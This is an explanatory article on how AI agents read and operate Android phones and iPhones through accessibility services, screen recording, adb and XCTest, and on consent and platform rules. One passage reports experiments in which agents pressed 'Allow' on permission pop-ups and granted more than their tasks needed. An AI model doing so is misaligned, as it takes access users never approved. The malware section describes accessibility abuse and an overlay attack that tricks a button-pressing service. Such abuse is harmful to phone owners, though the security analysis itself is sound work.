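# What AI agents may see and do on Android phones and iPhones: permissions, privacy and regulation

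## How an AI agent sees and operates a phone

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a smartphone by reading screens or app data and acting in apps. To send their partner a flight number from an email, for example, a person would open the email app, search for the airline, read the confirmation, switch to a messaging app, pick the partner's conversation, type the number and press Send. An agent asked to do this goes through much the same steps, with a large AI model choosing each one.

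The errand is small, but the agent uses two apps made by other companies, sees an inbox and a list of private conversations, and sends a message in the user's name. Android and iOS, the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, isolate apps from each other by default, so the agent can do none of this until someone gives it access. Most of the technical and legal disputes about phone agents are about who should decide what an agent may see and do.

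### The agent loop

Phone agents observe the screen, choose an action, perform it and check the result, repeating this loop until the task is complete.

An AI agent observes a phone by collecting a description of its current state. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android agent that users install like any other app. At each turn, the agent collects a screenshot, a structured list of the elements on the screen, the name of the app in front, and which text field, if any, would receive typing.

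The model then gets this observation, the user's request and a history of earlier actions, and chooses its next action. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that simulate app screens, includes the instructions for one such agent. The model must choose one action per turn from a short list that includes tapping, scrolling, typing, opening an app, going back, waiting and ending the task. For a tap, it must also give a point on the screenshot, in pixels from the top-left corner, so "open the airline's email" becomes something like "tap at 540, 812."

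Software on the phone, or on a computer connected to it, carries out the action. Ying and colleagues point out that a success signal from Android means only that the system accepted the operation. The action may still have failed, for example because a pop-up covered the button or the app opened the wrong page. Their agent therefore compares the screen before and after the action with the change the model predicted. If the change happened, the agent carries on. If nothing useful happened, it plans again, and if it has landed somewhere that does not fit the task, it tries to recover or stops. If the screen changed unexpectedly, it reasons from the new screen, and if the evidence is unclear, it looks again rather than assuming success. Before it presses a button such as Send or Pay, it also uses a smaller model to check whether every value the task requires is on the screen.

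This checking cut false claims of completion by about a third in their tests, with a similar success rate. It also requires the agent to observe the phone repeatedly. A task that takes a dozen taps involves at least a dozen observations, each of which may contain information the task didn't need.

### The sandbox and permissions

The sandbox limits an agent by stopping one app from reading or controlling another. According to Google's *Application Sandbox*, Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The core of the operating system then keeps apps apart, much as older shared computers separated users' accounts. An app that tries to read another app's data fails because it lacks the privileges. Similarly, under the rules in Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, an outside developer's app on an iPhone can get information other than its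 own only through services that the operating system explicitly provides.

An agent installed as an ordinary app therefore has access to little beyond its own screen and files. It can't open the email app's stored messages or press Send in the messaging app.

Phone designers had good reasons for this. On a traditional desktop computer, a program can generally do whatever the person running it can do, so a malicious program often doesn't need to break through any security barrier. Ransomware, for example, rewrites all the files its victim could have rewritten. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) explains that Android apps are "not considered to be fully authorized agents for user actions." If an app can't act with the user's full powers, nobody can trick the user into giving it access to all the other apps' data.

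They wrote this about apps in general, but it applies directly to phone agents, which need exactly the status that the rule withholds. Their list of threats includes reading another app's screen and injecting input into another app. A phone agent does both when it looks up a flight number in one app and presses Send in another. Unlike spyware, the agent is acting on a user's request, but its taps may look the same.

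A permission is an exception to the sandbox. It lets an app reach restricted data, such as the user's contacts, or take a restricted action, such as recording audio. Google's *Permissions on Android* divides permissions by how much they expose:

- Android grants low-risk permissions automatically when the user installs the app.
- For more sensitive ones, such as location or the camera, it shows a prompt with the options to allow or deny.
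- Only the platform and the phone's maker can define "special" permissions, which usually cover particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps. Users switch many of these on in the settings.
- It reserves "signature" permissions for apps that carry the same digital certificate as the app or operating system that defines the permission.

On the iPhone, Apple likewise controls access to calendars, contacts, photos, the camera, the microphone and several other kinds of data.

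For the flight errand, an agent must be able to look into apps and operate them, which is much broader access than any of the familiar permission prompts gives. Permission to read contacts, for example, gives it the address book but not the conversation with the partner. Android offers the broader access through accessibility services, which are programs for disabled users, and offers screen recording through an interface named MediaProjection. The iPhone allows comparable control only for software testing, through Apple's XCTest framework. Google's own guidance includes the principle of data minimization, under which an app uses only the data that a specific task requires. Such broad access is hard to reconcile with that principle, since the flight errand requires only one flight number.

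### Three ways to observe

An agent can observe a phone through screen images, the accessibility tree, or data that an app provides. These sources differ in what information they give the agent and in how much they expose that the task doesn't require.

Agents most often see what is on a phone through screenshots. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to convenience, since screenshots are easy to obtain, work across apps and devices, and show what the user actually sees. The app's developer doesn't have to prepare anything. But a screenshot includes everything on the screen, whether or not the task requires it. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to send a beach photo to a friend, which may also capture recent contacts, previews of other messages and unrelated photos. In the flight errand, screenshots of the inbox and the list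 of conversations may likewise include unrelated messages. Screenshots also often leave the phone, because the AI models that interpret them tend to be too demanding to run on it. *PriMobiBench* notes that a cloud service may then keep them in its logs for a time.

The accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on a screen that lets screen readers and similar aids describe an app to people who can't see or touch it in the usual way. Each element is a node in the tree. Google's reference page *AccessibilityNodeInfo* lists what a node can hold: its text, its position on the screen, whether it is enabled, checked or a password field, and which actions it supports.

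The tree can give an agent information that a screenshot can't. In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), who work on agents for desktop computers, use the example of a button. A screenshot can show the word "Send," but it usually doesn't reveal whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or whether software can press that button directly. The tree can supply both facts, but its accuracy depends on how well the app describes its elements. On Android, developers can describe a custom element however they like, and Liu and colleagues warn that real trees are often incomplete, out of date or misleading. Games, drawing surfaces and image-only buttons may have no useful description.

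For this reason some agents combine the two. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) sorts agents into those that use images, those that use text such as the accessibility tree, and hybrids. Coati is a hybrid that starts with the tree and uses the screenshot where the tree is too sparse. The tree can expose private information too, because if a preview of a friend's message is on the screen, its text will normally also be in the tree.

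An agent can also get data directly from an app, without looking at the screen. For example, an email app could have a built-in way to answer a request for upcoming flights and return only the flight number, so the agent would not see the rest of the inbox. However, the app's developer has to build this interface, and Ying and colleagues observe that most mobile apps don't offer one.

### Three ways to act

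The ways an agent can act correspond to the ways it can observe. It can simulate touches, perform actions on screen elements, or call functions that an app declares.

A simulated touch is a tap, swipe or keystroke that software produces in place of a finger. It works on nearly anything visible, including a game or an unlabeled icon. But it can easily miss, because the agent aims at a fixed point on the screen. If a banner appears at the top after the agent takes its screenshot and everything shifts down, the tap intended for the partner's conversation may open someone else's.

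An action on a screen element avoids this. The agent picks a node from the accessibility tree and asks the system to click it, scroll it or set its text, wherever it is on the screen. In Liu and colleagues' terms, this separates what an element is from where it appears. The agent can press the enabled Send button without working out its coordinates if the app has labeled the button properly.

A declared function lets an agent act in an app without pressing its buttons. A messaging app's developer might publish a function named "send message" that takes a recipient and some text, and the app's own code would then send the message. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes an Android framework of this kind, through which apps can offer services, data and actions to agents. Google requires the calling app to hold a specific permission to run these functions. If a developer has declared no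 function for a task, the agent has to operate the screen, which is the only practical way to use an app without a stable interface.

Seeing and acting are separate powers, and an operating system can grant an agent one without the other, though an agent usually needs both. Screen recording, for example, lets an agent see what is on the screen but not control the phone. A "send message" function could let it send messages without seeing earlier ones.

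### Whose consent is at stake

Android has an explicit rule, which Mayrhofer and colleagues call multi-party consent, that an action should go ahead only if the user, the platform and the developer all agree. By consent they mean the technical ways in which a party expresses or enforces its wishes, which differs from consent in privacy law.

In their example, four parties agree when one app shares data, such as an image, with another. The user agrees by choosing the destination from a menu, the first app's developer by allowing the item to be shared, and the second app's developer by accepting it. The platform agrees by passing the item along, and ensures that the receiving app gets nothing else through the same link. A flight number could be shared this way too, but when an agent reads it off the screen and types it into the other app, neither developer has to take part. The arrangement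 then involves only the user, the agent and whoever controls the operating system.

Mayrhofer and colleagues consider getting meaningful consent from the user the most difficult part of the scheme. People stop reading prompts when they see too many, and they may not understand what they are agreeing to. Where possible, Android's designers prefer narrow choices, such as sharing one contact instead of the whole address book, but permission to read the screen is about as broad as a permission can be.

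An agent that can press buttons can also grant permissions by pressing "Allow." *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) reports experiments that showed agents artificial permission pop-ups in five Android apps. The agents did not consistently grant as few permissions as possible, and their answers varied with the model, the task, the app that asked and the type of permission. The experiments used a single agent framework, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen on real phones, but they do show that a permission may have been approved by the agent rather than the user. Coati avoids the issue by leaving permission dialogs to the user.

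Google and Apple each set and enforce the rules for their own operating system. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who all worked at Google, acknowledge that this looks like a conflict of interest if the platform is treated as a single entity, but they prefer to think of it as many components that keep one another in check. This view reasonably addresses the concern that one faulty component could expose everything, but it does less to address the commercial concern that Google and Apple decide what rival agents can do while offering assistants of their own.

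Hundreds of companies build Android phones, so the maker is a separate party from the owner of the operating system. A maker can define special permissions and ship its own apps as part of the system, so it may be able to give an agent access that no downloaded app could get. Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system. An employer that manages a work phone can also block an agent's access.

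The app's developer controls which declared functions an agent can use, because an agent can't call a function that doesn't exist. The developer has less control over screen reading. The email company may have security, legal or business reasons to keep agents out, but it has to show the airline's confirmation on the screen for the user to read, and an agent that reads the screen may see it too.

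Other people whose data appears on the screen are rarely asked whether an agent may see it. A flight confirmation may name a fellow passenger, and a list of conversations shows what friends and colleagues have written. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how AI models handle data that concerns several people, such as a group photo or a contact list, which one of them can give away without the others' consent.

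When a user lets a phone agent read their inbox, the other people whose data is in it have not consented. Lawyers have already considered this problem with email. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyze their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a lot about Carol, who has not consented. European data protection bodies disapproved of this, and one of them recommended a rule that processing based on a user's consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data is involved.

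There is some evidence that these other people would care. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 participants to judge hypothetical messages that disclosed private information, sent either by a person or by that person's AI agent. Participants in the role of recipient were less willing to accept messages that fully identified the person concerned if an agent had sent them. Acceptance fell by 28 to 30 percentage points when the information was about the sender, and by 13 to 15 points when it was about someone else. Among participants who imagined sharing their own information through an agent, acceptance of messages that fully identified them but left out the finer details fell by about 24 points. Those who imagined someone else passing on information about them showed no significant shift. Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's user should not be the sole authority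 on what it discloses, especially when sensitive information belongs to another person. Their study covers what an agent sends, but friends whose messages it only scrolls past on the way to the partner's conversation would probably never know it had seen them.

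## Android's accessibility and screen-recording permissions before AI agents

Android has let some apps read and operate others since version 1.6, released in 2009, when Google added its framework for accessibility services. One such service, Google's screen reader TalkBack, reads the contents of the screen aloud to blind users. Another, Switch Access, lets people who have trouble with a touchscreen control the phone through physical buttons. A screen reader is of little use if it works in only a few apps, so this exception to the sandbox covers nearly all apps. In 2014, Android 5 added an interface that lets apps record the screen. Google designed neither feature for AI, but developers and criminals were using accessibility services for purposes unrelated to disability long before phone agents appeared.

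### How an accessibility service works

Any Android developer can include an accessibility service in an ordinary app. The developer declares the service in the app's manifest, a file that describes the app's contents to Android, and protects it with a permission named BIND_ACCESSIBILITY_SERVICE. This permission ensures that only Android can connect to the service, so other apps can't take control of it, but it doesn't let the service read anything.

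The developer also lists the service's abilities in a configuration file. A service that reads the contents of windows or makes gestures must declare this, according to Android Developers' *Create an accessibility service*. The developer can name the apps whose activity the service will follow. If they don't, it follows every app on the phone, according to Android Developers' *Create your own accessibility service (Views)*.

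Only the user can switch on an accessibility service, by finding it in the phone's settings and confirming a warning that lists its abilities. This takes more effort than tapping "Allow" on a pop-up, but the decision applies to the whole phone, so the user can't let the service read their email app without also letting it read their banking app.

Switching on an app's accessibility service also overrides the user's narrower decisions about what the app can access. *A11y and Privacy don’t have to be mutually exclusive* (Huang, Backes and Bugiel, 2021) gives the example of an app without permission to read the user's contacts. With its accessibility service on, the app can read the names and numbers anyway whenever the Contacts app shows them.

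Permission to run an accessibility service has no expiry date. According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityService*, a service stops only when the user turns it off in the settings or when it disables itself. Android starts it again after the phone restarts. By comparison, a user can let an app access their location just once.

While the service is on, Android sends it accessibility events, which are short reports of what is happening in other apps. For example, Android sends one when the user taps a button or types in a field, when a window opens, or when a notification arrives. Many events identify the screen element they came from, and the service can use that element to reach the rest of the accessibility tree. It can also retrieve the current window's tree at any time.

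The login screen of a banking app might have a tree like this one, which leaves out most of the detail:

```
Window "Example Bank"
  Text        "Welcome back"
  Text field  "Email"        contains "ana@example.com"
                             actions: focus, set text
  Text field  "Password"     contains "••••••••" (password field)
                             actions: focus, set text
  Checkbox    "Remember me"  not checked
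                             actions: click
  Button      "Sign in"      enabled, from (60, 900) to (1020, 1020)
                             actions: click
```

The service gets the email address as plain text. For a password, it normally gets the dots that a standard Android field shows on the screen.

To sign in, the service would set the text of the password field and then ask Android to click the button. If the app's developer had drawn the button without describing it, the service could instead make a gesture, such as a tap at the button's center, (540, 960). A gesture consists of a path and a duration. Google's example of a swipe runs from 100 to 500 pixels across the screen in half a second. The service can also take actions that don't belong to any one app, such as going back, returning to the home screen, opening the notifications or locking the phone.

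Android 7 let accessibility services perform gestures, and Android 11 let them take screenshots, according to Android Developers' *AccessibilityServiceInfo*. Since Android 11, a single accessibility service has been able to supply everything in the agent loop except the model that makes the decisions.

### Screen recording through MediaProjection

MediaProjection lets an app capture the screen as a stream of images. When an app requests this, Android shows the user a consent dialog. If the user agrees, the app receives a token, which it uses to create a virtual display, a copy of the screen that it can save as a video, cast to a television or, if the app is an agent, pass to an AI model.

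Screen recording gives an app only the screen's pixels, not the accessibility tree, and doesn't let it act on what they show. An agent would need another permission to type a flight number into a messaging app, for example.

Consent to a screen recording also lasts for much less time than consent to an accessibility service. According to Android Developers' *Media projection*, an app must ask for consent again before each session. Android 14, released in 2023, enforces this by stopping an app with a security error if it tries to reuse an earlier consent or start a second capture with the same token.

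Users can also share one app instead of the whole screen. This option arrived in Android 14's second quarterly update, which Romano (2024) announced on March 11, 2024, in *Enhanced screen sharing capabilities in Android 14*, though Google's documentation often credits it to Android 14 in general. The recording then leaves out notifications, the status bar and everything else outside the chosen app. The recording app's developer can leave out this option, so that the user can share only the whole screen or nothing. Sharing one app would keep a lot of private information away from an agent, but many errands involve more than one app. For the flight errand, the user would have to share the email app and then go through the dialog again for the messaging app.

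The next changes came in the first quarterly update to Android 15, in late 2024. Google had found that people were exposing financial and other private information because they didn't realize an app was still capturing their screen. Android now shows a large marker in the status bar whenever an app records or shares the screen, and the user can tap it to stop. The news site Android Authority, which found the markers in a test version, reported that they also show how long the session has lasted.

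The same update made Android end a session when the user locks the phone, as Android Authority confirmed on its own devices. In earlier versions, a screen share started by a third-party app continued after the phone was locked. The change makes MediaProjection safer but less useful to an agent meant to finish a long task while the phone is in someone's pocket.

### The default assistant and adb

Android lets the user choose one app as the default assistant, a role that Google's assistant usually fills. When the user calls up the assistant, for example by holding down a button, Android can give it the text and structure of the current screen, along with a screenshot. The user can switch off either in the settings.

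This access dates from Android 6, in 2015. It suits answering a question about what is on the screen, such as when a flight lands, better than carrying out a task, because the assistant sees the screen when the user calls it and the role doesn't generally let it press buttons in other apps. Only one app can have the role at a time, so the maker of a rival agent has to persuade users to replace the assistant that came with the phone.

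The Android Debug Bridge (adb), which developers use to test apps from a computer, allows much more. To set it up, the phone's owner opens a hidden menu by tapping the phone's build number seven times, turns on debugging, connects the computer and approves it in a prompt. The computer can then send commands to take a screenshot, save the accessibility tree to a file, type text or tap at given coordinates. The command "input tap 540 960", for example, would press the Sign in button in the tree above. The computer can also install apps and grant them many permissions without anyone touching the phone.

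With Android Debug Bridge (adb), a researcher can connect an AI model to almost any Android phone in a few minutes without writing an app. Since Android 11, the connection can also run over Wi-Fi. Adb is poorly suited to consumer products because most people won't turn on developer settings, and those who do give the connected computer broad access to their phone.

### Automation apps, password managers and malware

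An accessibility service is useful when one app needs to operate another. heise online's *Android 17* mentions the automation app Tasker, which can run a series of steps when triggered, and the password manager Bitwarden, which finds and fills in login fields in other apps.

Diao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Kindness is a Risky Business*, measured how common such uses were. They collected 91,605 apps from Google Play in 2018, leaving out games, and found accessibility services in only 337 of them. These were popular apps, however, and more than half had over a million installations. Developers normally write a description of each service to tell users why it needs access, so Diao and colleagues used software to sort the services by what their descriptions said:

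- 30.8% read notifications, mostly for apps that replace the home screen, lock screen or status bar.
- 17.9% closed other apps running in the background.
- 7.1% carried out automatic actions, such as a series of clicks.
- 5.5% filled in text, usually usernames and passwords.
- 18.8% had descriptions too vague to classify.

Only 11 apps mentioned users with disabilities. Diao and colleagues counted all other uses as misuse, even harmless ones, following Google's documentation, which reserves accessibility services for helping disabled people. This classification groups password managers with apps that conceal what they do. The figures also depend on developers describing their apps honestly, as Huang and colleagues pointed out.

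Many of the apps were getting around other restrictions. For example, Android doesn't let an ordinary app force another one to stop, but an accessibility service can open the other app's page in the settings and press "Force stop", as a person would. Services installed and removed apps the same way.

The descriptions also show that the warning dialog may do little to protect people, because the app that wants access can explain the request to users before they decide. Network Master, an app that claimed to extend battery life, told its users, "If you receive warnings about privacy, please ignore."

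Criminals have also taken advantage of Android's accessibility permission. FluBot, a program that steals banking details, spread through text messages with a link to a fake FedEx app. According to Esper, which makes software for managing Android devices, FluBot persuaded victims to switch on its accessibility service, then collected personal information and attacked their banking apps. SharkBot, TeaBot, Anatsa and many similar programs have misused the same permission.

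Once a user has switched on a malicious accessibility service, it can steal from them by reading what they type and sending it to a server, or by covering their banking app with a fake login page when they open it. Some malware presses "Allow" on permission pop-ups for itself, or enters a transfer in the banking app and confirms it. All of this uses the functions that a screen reader or voice-control app needs.

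*AccessiLeaks* (Naseri, Borges and colleagues, 2019) found that switching on an accessibility service left 72% of the top finance apps and 80% of the top social media apps open to eavesdropping, including on logins and passwords.

Even a legitimate accessibility service can be dangerous, because other apps can exploit it. Diao and colleagues demonstrated this with independent app stores that used accessibility services to press "Install" for the user after a download. The store's service checked that Android's installer was open and showed the right app name. In the attack, a malicious app with no special privileges waited for a popular app such as WhatsApp to finish downloading, then immediately opened the installer for its own fake WhatsApp on top of the real one. The two windows produced nearly identical events, so the store's service pressed "Install" on the fake. With the delay tuned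 to the test phone, the fake installer covered the real one almost every time. At least 11 app stores, with tens of millions of users, were vulnerable. A similar attack could work against a phone agent that presses buttons for its user.

### Google's first restrictions

In 2017, Google told developers that it would remove apps from the Play Store if they used accessibility services for anything except helping disabled people. Google backed down after developers protested, according to Malwarebytes' *Google cracks down on Android apps abusing accessibility*. Huang and colleagues add that Google paused the removals after realizing how popular the other uses were.

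Google also built narrower replacements for some of those uses. Android's autofill framework, for example, lets a password manager fill in a login form without monitoring the rest of the phone. Android had offered a separate way to read notifications since version 4.3, but Diao and colleagues found that some developers still used accessibility services for this in 2018 so that their apps would work on older phones.

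The next restrictions came on November 3, 2021. Under Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, developers whose apps target Android 12 and include an accessibility service must submit a declaration form and get Google Play's approval. They must explain what the service is for and provide a video showing either the service in use or the notice it shows users.

These rules rely on a label, isAccessibilityTool, which Microsoft's *AccessibilityServiceInfo.IsAccessibilityTool Property* dates to API level 31 (Android 12). Developers may apply it only to apps whose main purpose is to support people with disabilities. Screen readers, braille systems and switch controls qualify, but automation tools, password managers, antivirus programs and assistants don't. Google also rules out a voice assistant for the general public, even if it sometimes helps people who have difficulty using their hands.

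Apps without the label could still use accessibility services, and Google wrote that it was "not blocking use of this API." But these apps had to show a separate notice inside the app, explain what data they would read and how they would use it, and get the user's active agreement. Android also reminds users of the privacy risks after an unlabeled service has been on for a while. Under the 2021 rules, a phone agent could therefore use accessibility services if it met these conditions, until Google banned autonomous use in 2026.

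Play Store rules don't cover apps that people download from elsewhere, which is how FluBot spread. Android 13, released in 2022, therefore made it harder to switch on an accessibility service in an app that came from a web page or a message. Android grays out the switch until the user goes to the app's information page and allows "restricted settings." Google exempted apps from other app stores, which use a different installation method, and malware authors soon began to imitate that method.

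### How apps hide content

App developers can also protect their own screens. The oldest protection is FLAG_SECURE, a setting they apply to a window. Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* explains that Android then blocks screenshots of the window and keeps it off displays that aren't secure, such as a television. The window appears blank in recordings, and an accessibility service that tries to screenshot it gets an error.

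The FLAG_SECURE setting for windows has existed since API level 1, the first version of Android, according to an answer reposted on coderapp. Some accounts date it to Android 4.2 because Google introduced a different setting with the same name in that version.

FLAG_SECURE has gaps. *PSA* (2016), from CommonsWare, a publisher of guides for Android developers, warned that drop-down lists, autocomplete suggestions and some pop-up messages open in separate windows that don't inherit the setting. Their contents could therefore leak into recordings and into the data that Android gives the default assistant. Google also cautions that FLAG_SECURE sometimes fails to detect a recording in progress.

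FLAG_SECURE's bigger limitation for privacy is that it hides only images. A banking app may look black in a recording while its accessibility tree still contains the customer's balance as text. Blind customers need that text so that a screen reader can read the balance aloud.

For years, developers had no good way to protect the accessibility tree. They could mark an element as unimportant for accessibility, but Huang and colleagues note that an accessibility service can ignore the mark. When such protections do work, they also shut out disabled people. If a bank hides the account number field, a customer who depends on a screen reader or voice control can't use it.

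The accessibilityDataSensitive attribute mostly solves this problem. When a developer applies it to part of a screen, only services with the isAccessibilityTool label can read that part or act on it, so a screen reader can still use it but an automation app or a phone agent cannot. According to Android Developers' *Enhancing Android security*, the attribute also takes effect automatically wherever a developer has told Android to ignore taps on a button that another app is covering. An engineer at the finance company Revolut welcomed the attribute on the Android Developers Blog (2025), because Revolut had previously had to write its own protection against this type of malware.

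Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2023), an official list of changes, includes the attribute among the additions in Android 14. Google's post, a security guide on Android Developers and the article in heise online incorrectly present it as new in Android 16, which came out in 2025.

Since developers label their own apps, the protection depends on false labels being caught. Google says the Play Store will reject apps with false labels and Play Protect, its malware scanner, will block them on users' phones. The protection also depends on app developers using the attribute, and many didn't use the earlier protections. Developers who use it and also set FLAG_SECURE can now keep a phone agent from reading their apps' screens through images or the accessibility tree.

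### An attempt to divide the permission

None of these measures changed the basic design, in which a service gets either broad access or none. Huang and colleagues asked whether Android could grant partial access instead. They first checked whether malware uses accessibility services differently from other apps, using a sample of 95 apps: 55 malicious ones from public collections, 35 "utility" apps, such as battery savers and password managers, and five for disabled users. Some apps contained more than one service.

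| Type of app | Services | Follow all apps | Can read windows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 57 | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| Utility | 36 | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| For disabled users | 8 | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The last row covers only eight services, so its percentages are rough. Still, the apps for disabled users clearly didn't request less access than the malware did, so Android can't identify malicious services by how much access they request.

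Malicious and legitimate apps also couldn't be told apart by the functions they used. Some malware reads the screen and presses buttons to install apps secretly, but a voice-control app also reads the screen and presses buttons. McAfee Safe Family, a parental-control app, sends a record of a child's web and app use to the company's server, much as spyware would.

Huang and colleagues could tell the groups apart only by following a task from what triggered it to where the data went. A screen reader turns the text on the screen into sound, while spyware sends it over the internet. Switch Access may press the same "Install" button as malware, but only after the user has pressed a key. Android can't check this because it happens inside the app.

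One solution was to split an accessibility service into parts and put each in its own sandbox. One part detects what the user wants, another reads the screen or clicks, and another produces the output, such as speech. The main app passes information between the parts, but it generally handles only references to that information and can't use them to read it.

They rebuilt two existing apps this way. In their version of TalkBack, the part that reads the screen can't connect to the internet, and the part that speaks can't do anything else. In EVA Facial Mouse, which lets people move a pointer with their head, the part with camera access works out where the user wants to click. Another part then clicks there without access to the button's text.

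The conversion required changes to more than 3,000 of TalkBack's roughly 27,000 lines of code and more than 1,000 of EVA Facial Mouse's roughly 9,000. In tests on a Pixel 2 XL, TalkBack took 7.8 milliseconds (73%) longer to respond and EVA Facial Mouse took 13.9 milliseconds (89%) longer, but these delays are too short for a person to notice. The tests measured only speed, so the argument for better security relies on the design itself.

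That design has weaknesses, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A malicious app could still click blindly at positions its author chose in advance. Android also can't control what happens to data once a service has sent it off the phone for processing. And users would have to approve rules about where data may go, even though they already struggle with much simpler permission prompts.

Huang and colleagues also left open how to handle apps that automate tedious tasks, since a series of automatic clicks can look just like malware navigating the settings. Phone agents make this problem harder because they have to read the screen to decide what to press, and they usually send what they read to a model on a server. The proposed design protects users by never letting one part of an app do all of these things.

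## The iPhone's closed apps and its testing-only route

Apple offers no equivalent of Android's accessibility services. An app from the App Store can't read the elements on another app's screen or press its buttons, and no setting changes this. An outside program can do both only as part of a software test, which someone has to set up and start from a computer.

### What an ordinary app can't do

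Apple's sandbox works much like Android's, but with fewer exceptions. Apple explains that each app keeps its files in its own directory, at a random location, and can run in the background only through functions the system provides. Many other abilities require an entitlement, a digitally signed entry in the app that names what the app may use. Nobody can alter an entitlement after signing, and some require Apple's approval.

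*ios-agent*, an open-source tool that lets AI models operate iPhones, runs on a Mac because of restrictions on iPhone apps. According to its documentation, the sandbox prevents an iPhone app from accessing other apps, and the app cannot use the accessibility interface even if the user consents.

In November 2026, a developer wrote on Apple Developer Forums' *ReplayKit* board about a user who wanted to see details that another company's app displays only after someone presses its "Details" button. The user had agreed to let the developer's app press the button, but the developer had found no public way to do this. Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, has no action that taps inside another app. App Intents, the framework through which apps declare actions for Siri and Shortcuts, works only if the other app's developer has declared the right action.

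An iPhone app also isn't notified when the user opens a different app, and it can't bring itself back to the front, according to a reply in the forum thread *Supported ways to intervene on app-open and on a schedule (non-blocking)*. If an agent installed on an iPhone opened the email app to look for the flight number, it couldn't read the confirmation or return to the screen to ask the user for the number.

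Apple's own accessibility features don't have these problems. VoiceOver reads the screen aloud to blind users and lets them operate apps with gestures. Voice Control presses a button when the user speaks its name. Switch Control highlights items one at a time until the user presses a switch to pick one, which it can then tap automatically.

These features rely on labels that developers attach to the elements in their apps. In Apple's *Xcode, agents, and you* (2026), two engineers asked a coding agent to add such labels to a workout app and then turned on VoiceOver, which read out "Start New Workout button." So the iPhone has an accessibility tree with much the same information as Android's. But only Apple can write a screen reader for the iPhone, whereas any company can write one for Android.

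### Screen broadcasting with ReplayKit

An iPhone app can see other apps' screens through ReplayKit, Apple's framework for recording and broadcasting. In March 2026, a developer wanted an app to read people's conversations in messaging apps and suggest replies as they chatted. An Apple engineer replied in *Implementation of Screen Recording permissions for background OCR utility* that ReplayKit was "the only option for this sort of thing on iOS."

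ReplayKit could originally broadcast only the app that called it. Its second version, which Apple described in a 2018 talk, can broadcast the whole system, so the broadcast continues as the user moves between apps. The user starts and stops it from Control Center, the iPhone's panel of quick settings. An app can bring up the same menu, but the user must tap "Start Broadcast." A red indicator then stays in the status bar.

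A system process captures the screen and hands the images and sound to a broadcast extension, a small program that comes with the app but runs separately from it. According to Apple's *ReplayKit security in iOS and iPadOS*, the main app has no access to the broadcast. The extension normally uploads the video to a company's servers, where an AI model could read it. However, the extension receives no accessibility tree and cannot send touches back. For the flight errand, the user would have to do all the tapping, but an agent could read the flight number from the video once the user had opened the right email.

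ReplayKit resembles Android's MediaProjection in this respect, but it is harder to build an assistant on. One developer who used ReplayKit to identify the open app reported that the image recognition pushed against the 50 MB memory limit for extensions. Another, who was building a translation app for accessibility, tried to show the translation over the original app in a floating video window. *ReplayKit captures AVPictureInPictureVideoCallViewController recursively* describes how ReplayKit captured that window too, producing an endless series of windows within windows. The Apple engineer who recommended ReplayKit wasn't sure a broadcast would reliably stay active while the user switched apps.

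Apps can't start a recording without the user's tap. In July 2026, a developer asked in *Programmatic / Background Trigger for ReplayKit Broadcast (Without User Intervention)* whether any interface, entitlement or device-management setting would allow it, and an Apple engineer answered no. As far as the engineer knew, even an employer managing a company phone couldn't do it.

Apple's App Store rules also require an app to get explicit consent and show a clear visual sign whenever it records a user's activity. In 2019, Apple enforced this rule against developers whose analytics code recorded what people did in their apps without telling them (MacRumors, *Apple Forces Developers to Remove Screen Recording Code From iOS Apps*, 2019). It is less clear whether an app may pass a broadcast to an AI model. In September 2026, a developer pointed out on the forum that remote-support apps already let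 a human helper watch a customer's screen, and asked whether software could take the helper's place. The post had no replies by late November.

### Setting up an iPhone for testing

An agent that is to act on an iPhone, rather than only watch, needs XCTest. App developers use this framework to check that their apps still work after a change, for example by having a test open the login page, type a password and press the button. Appium's *Device Preparation*, from an open-source project for automating apps, and Apple's *Enabling Developer Mode on a device* set out what the owner of an iPhone has to do first:

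1. Connect the iPhone to a Mac that has Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, and accept the "Trust This Computer" prompt.
2. Turn on Developer Mode in the privacy and security settings. The switch appears only after someone has begun pairing the phone with a Mac. The iPhone warns that Developer Mode reduces its security, restarts, and asks for confirmation and the passcode.
3. Turn on "Enable UI Automation" in the developer settings, which are now visible.
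4. Sign the test program with an Apple account and install it.
5. Start the test from the Mac.

An iPhone checks the signature on the code it runs, and a program from outside the App Store needs a provisioning profile, a file that authorizes it to run on that phone. Free and paid Apple accounts both work, though according to Appium's *Provisioning Profile* the automatic setup is only for paid ones. A profile from a free account expires after seven days, and the owner must then sign the program again. ios-agent's maintainers couldn't repeat their test on a physical iPhone because its profile had expired, so their published results for the phone are from an older version of iOS than their simulator results.

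Developers can avoid most of these steps with a simulator, an imitation iPhone that runs on a Mac. It doesn't need a signed test program, but it also doesn't have the email and messages on the user's real phone.

### How a test becomes a remote control

When the Mac starts the test, a background process on the iPhone named testmanagerd launches a test runner, which is separate from the app under test. Apple's 2015 presentation *UI Testing in Xcode* lists "permission to use Accessibility" among the special requirements for UI testing. This permission gives a test the kind of access that an App Store app can't get.

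The runner can then search the screen for an element by its type or label, or take a snapshot of an element and everything inside it. It can also capture the screen as an image. It can send taps, long presses, drags and typing to an element or to a point on the screen. Apple documents these functions as *XCUIAutomation*, a part of XCTest, and presents them as a way for developers to test their own apps. But the runner can operate other apps too, including the iPhone's settings.

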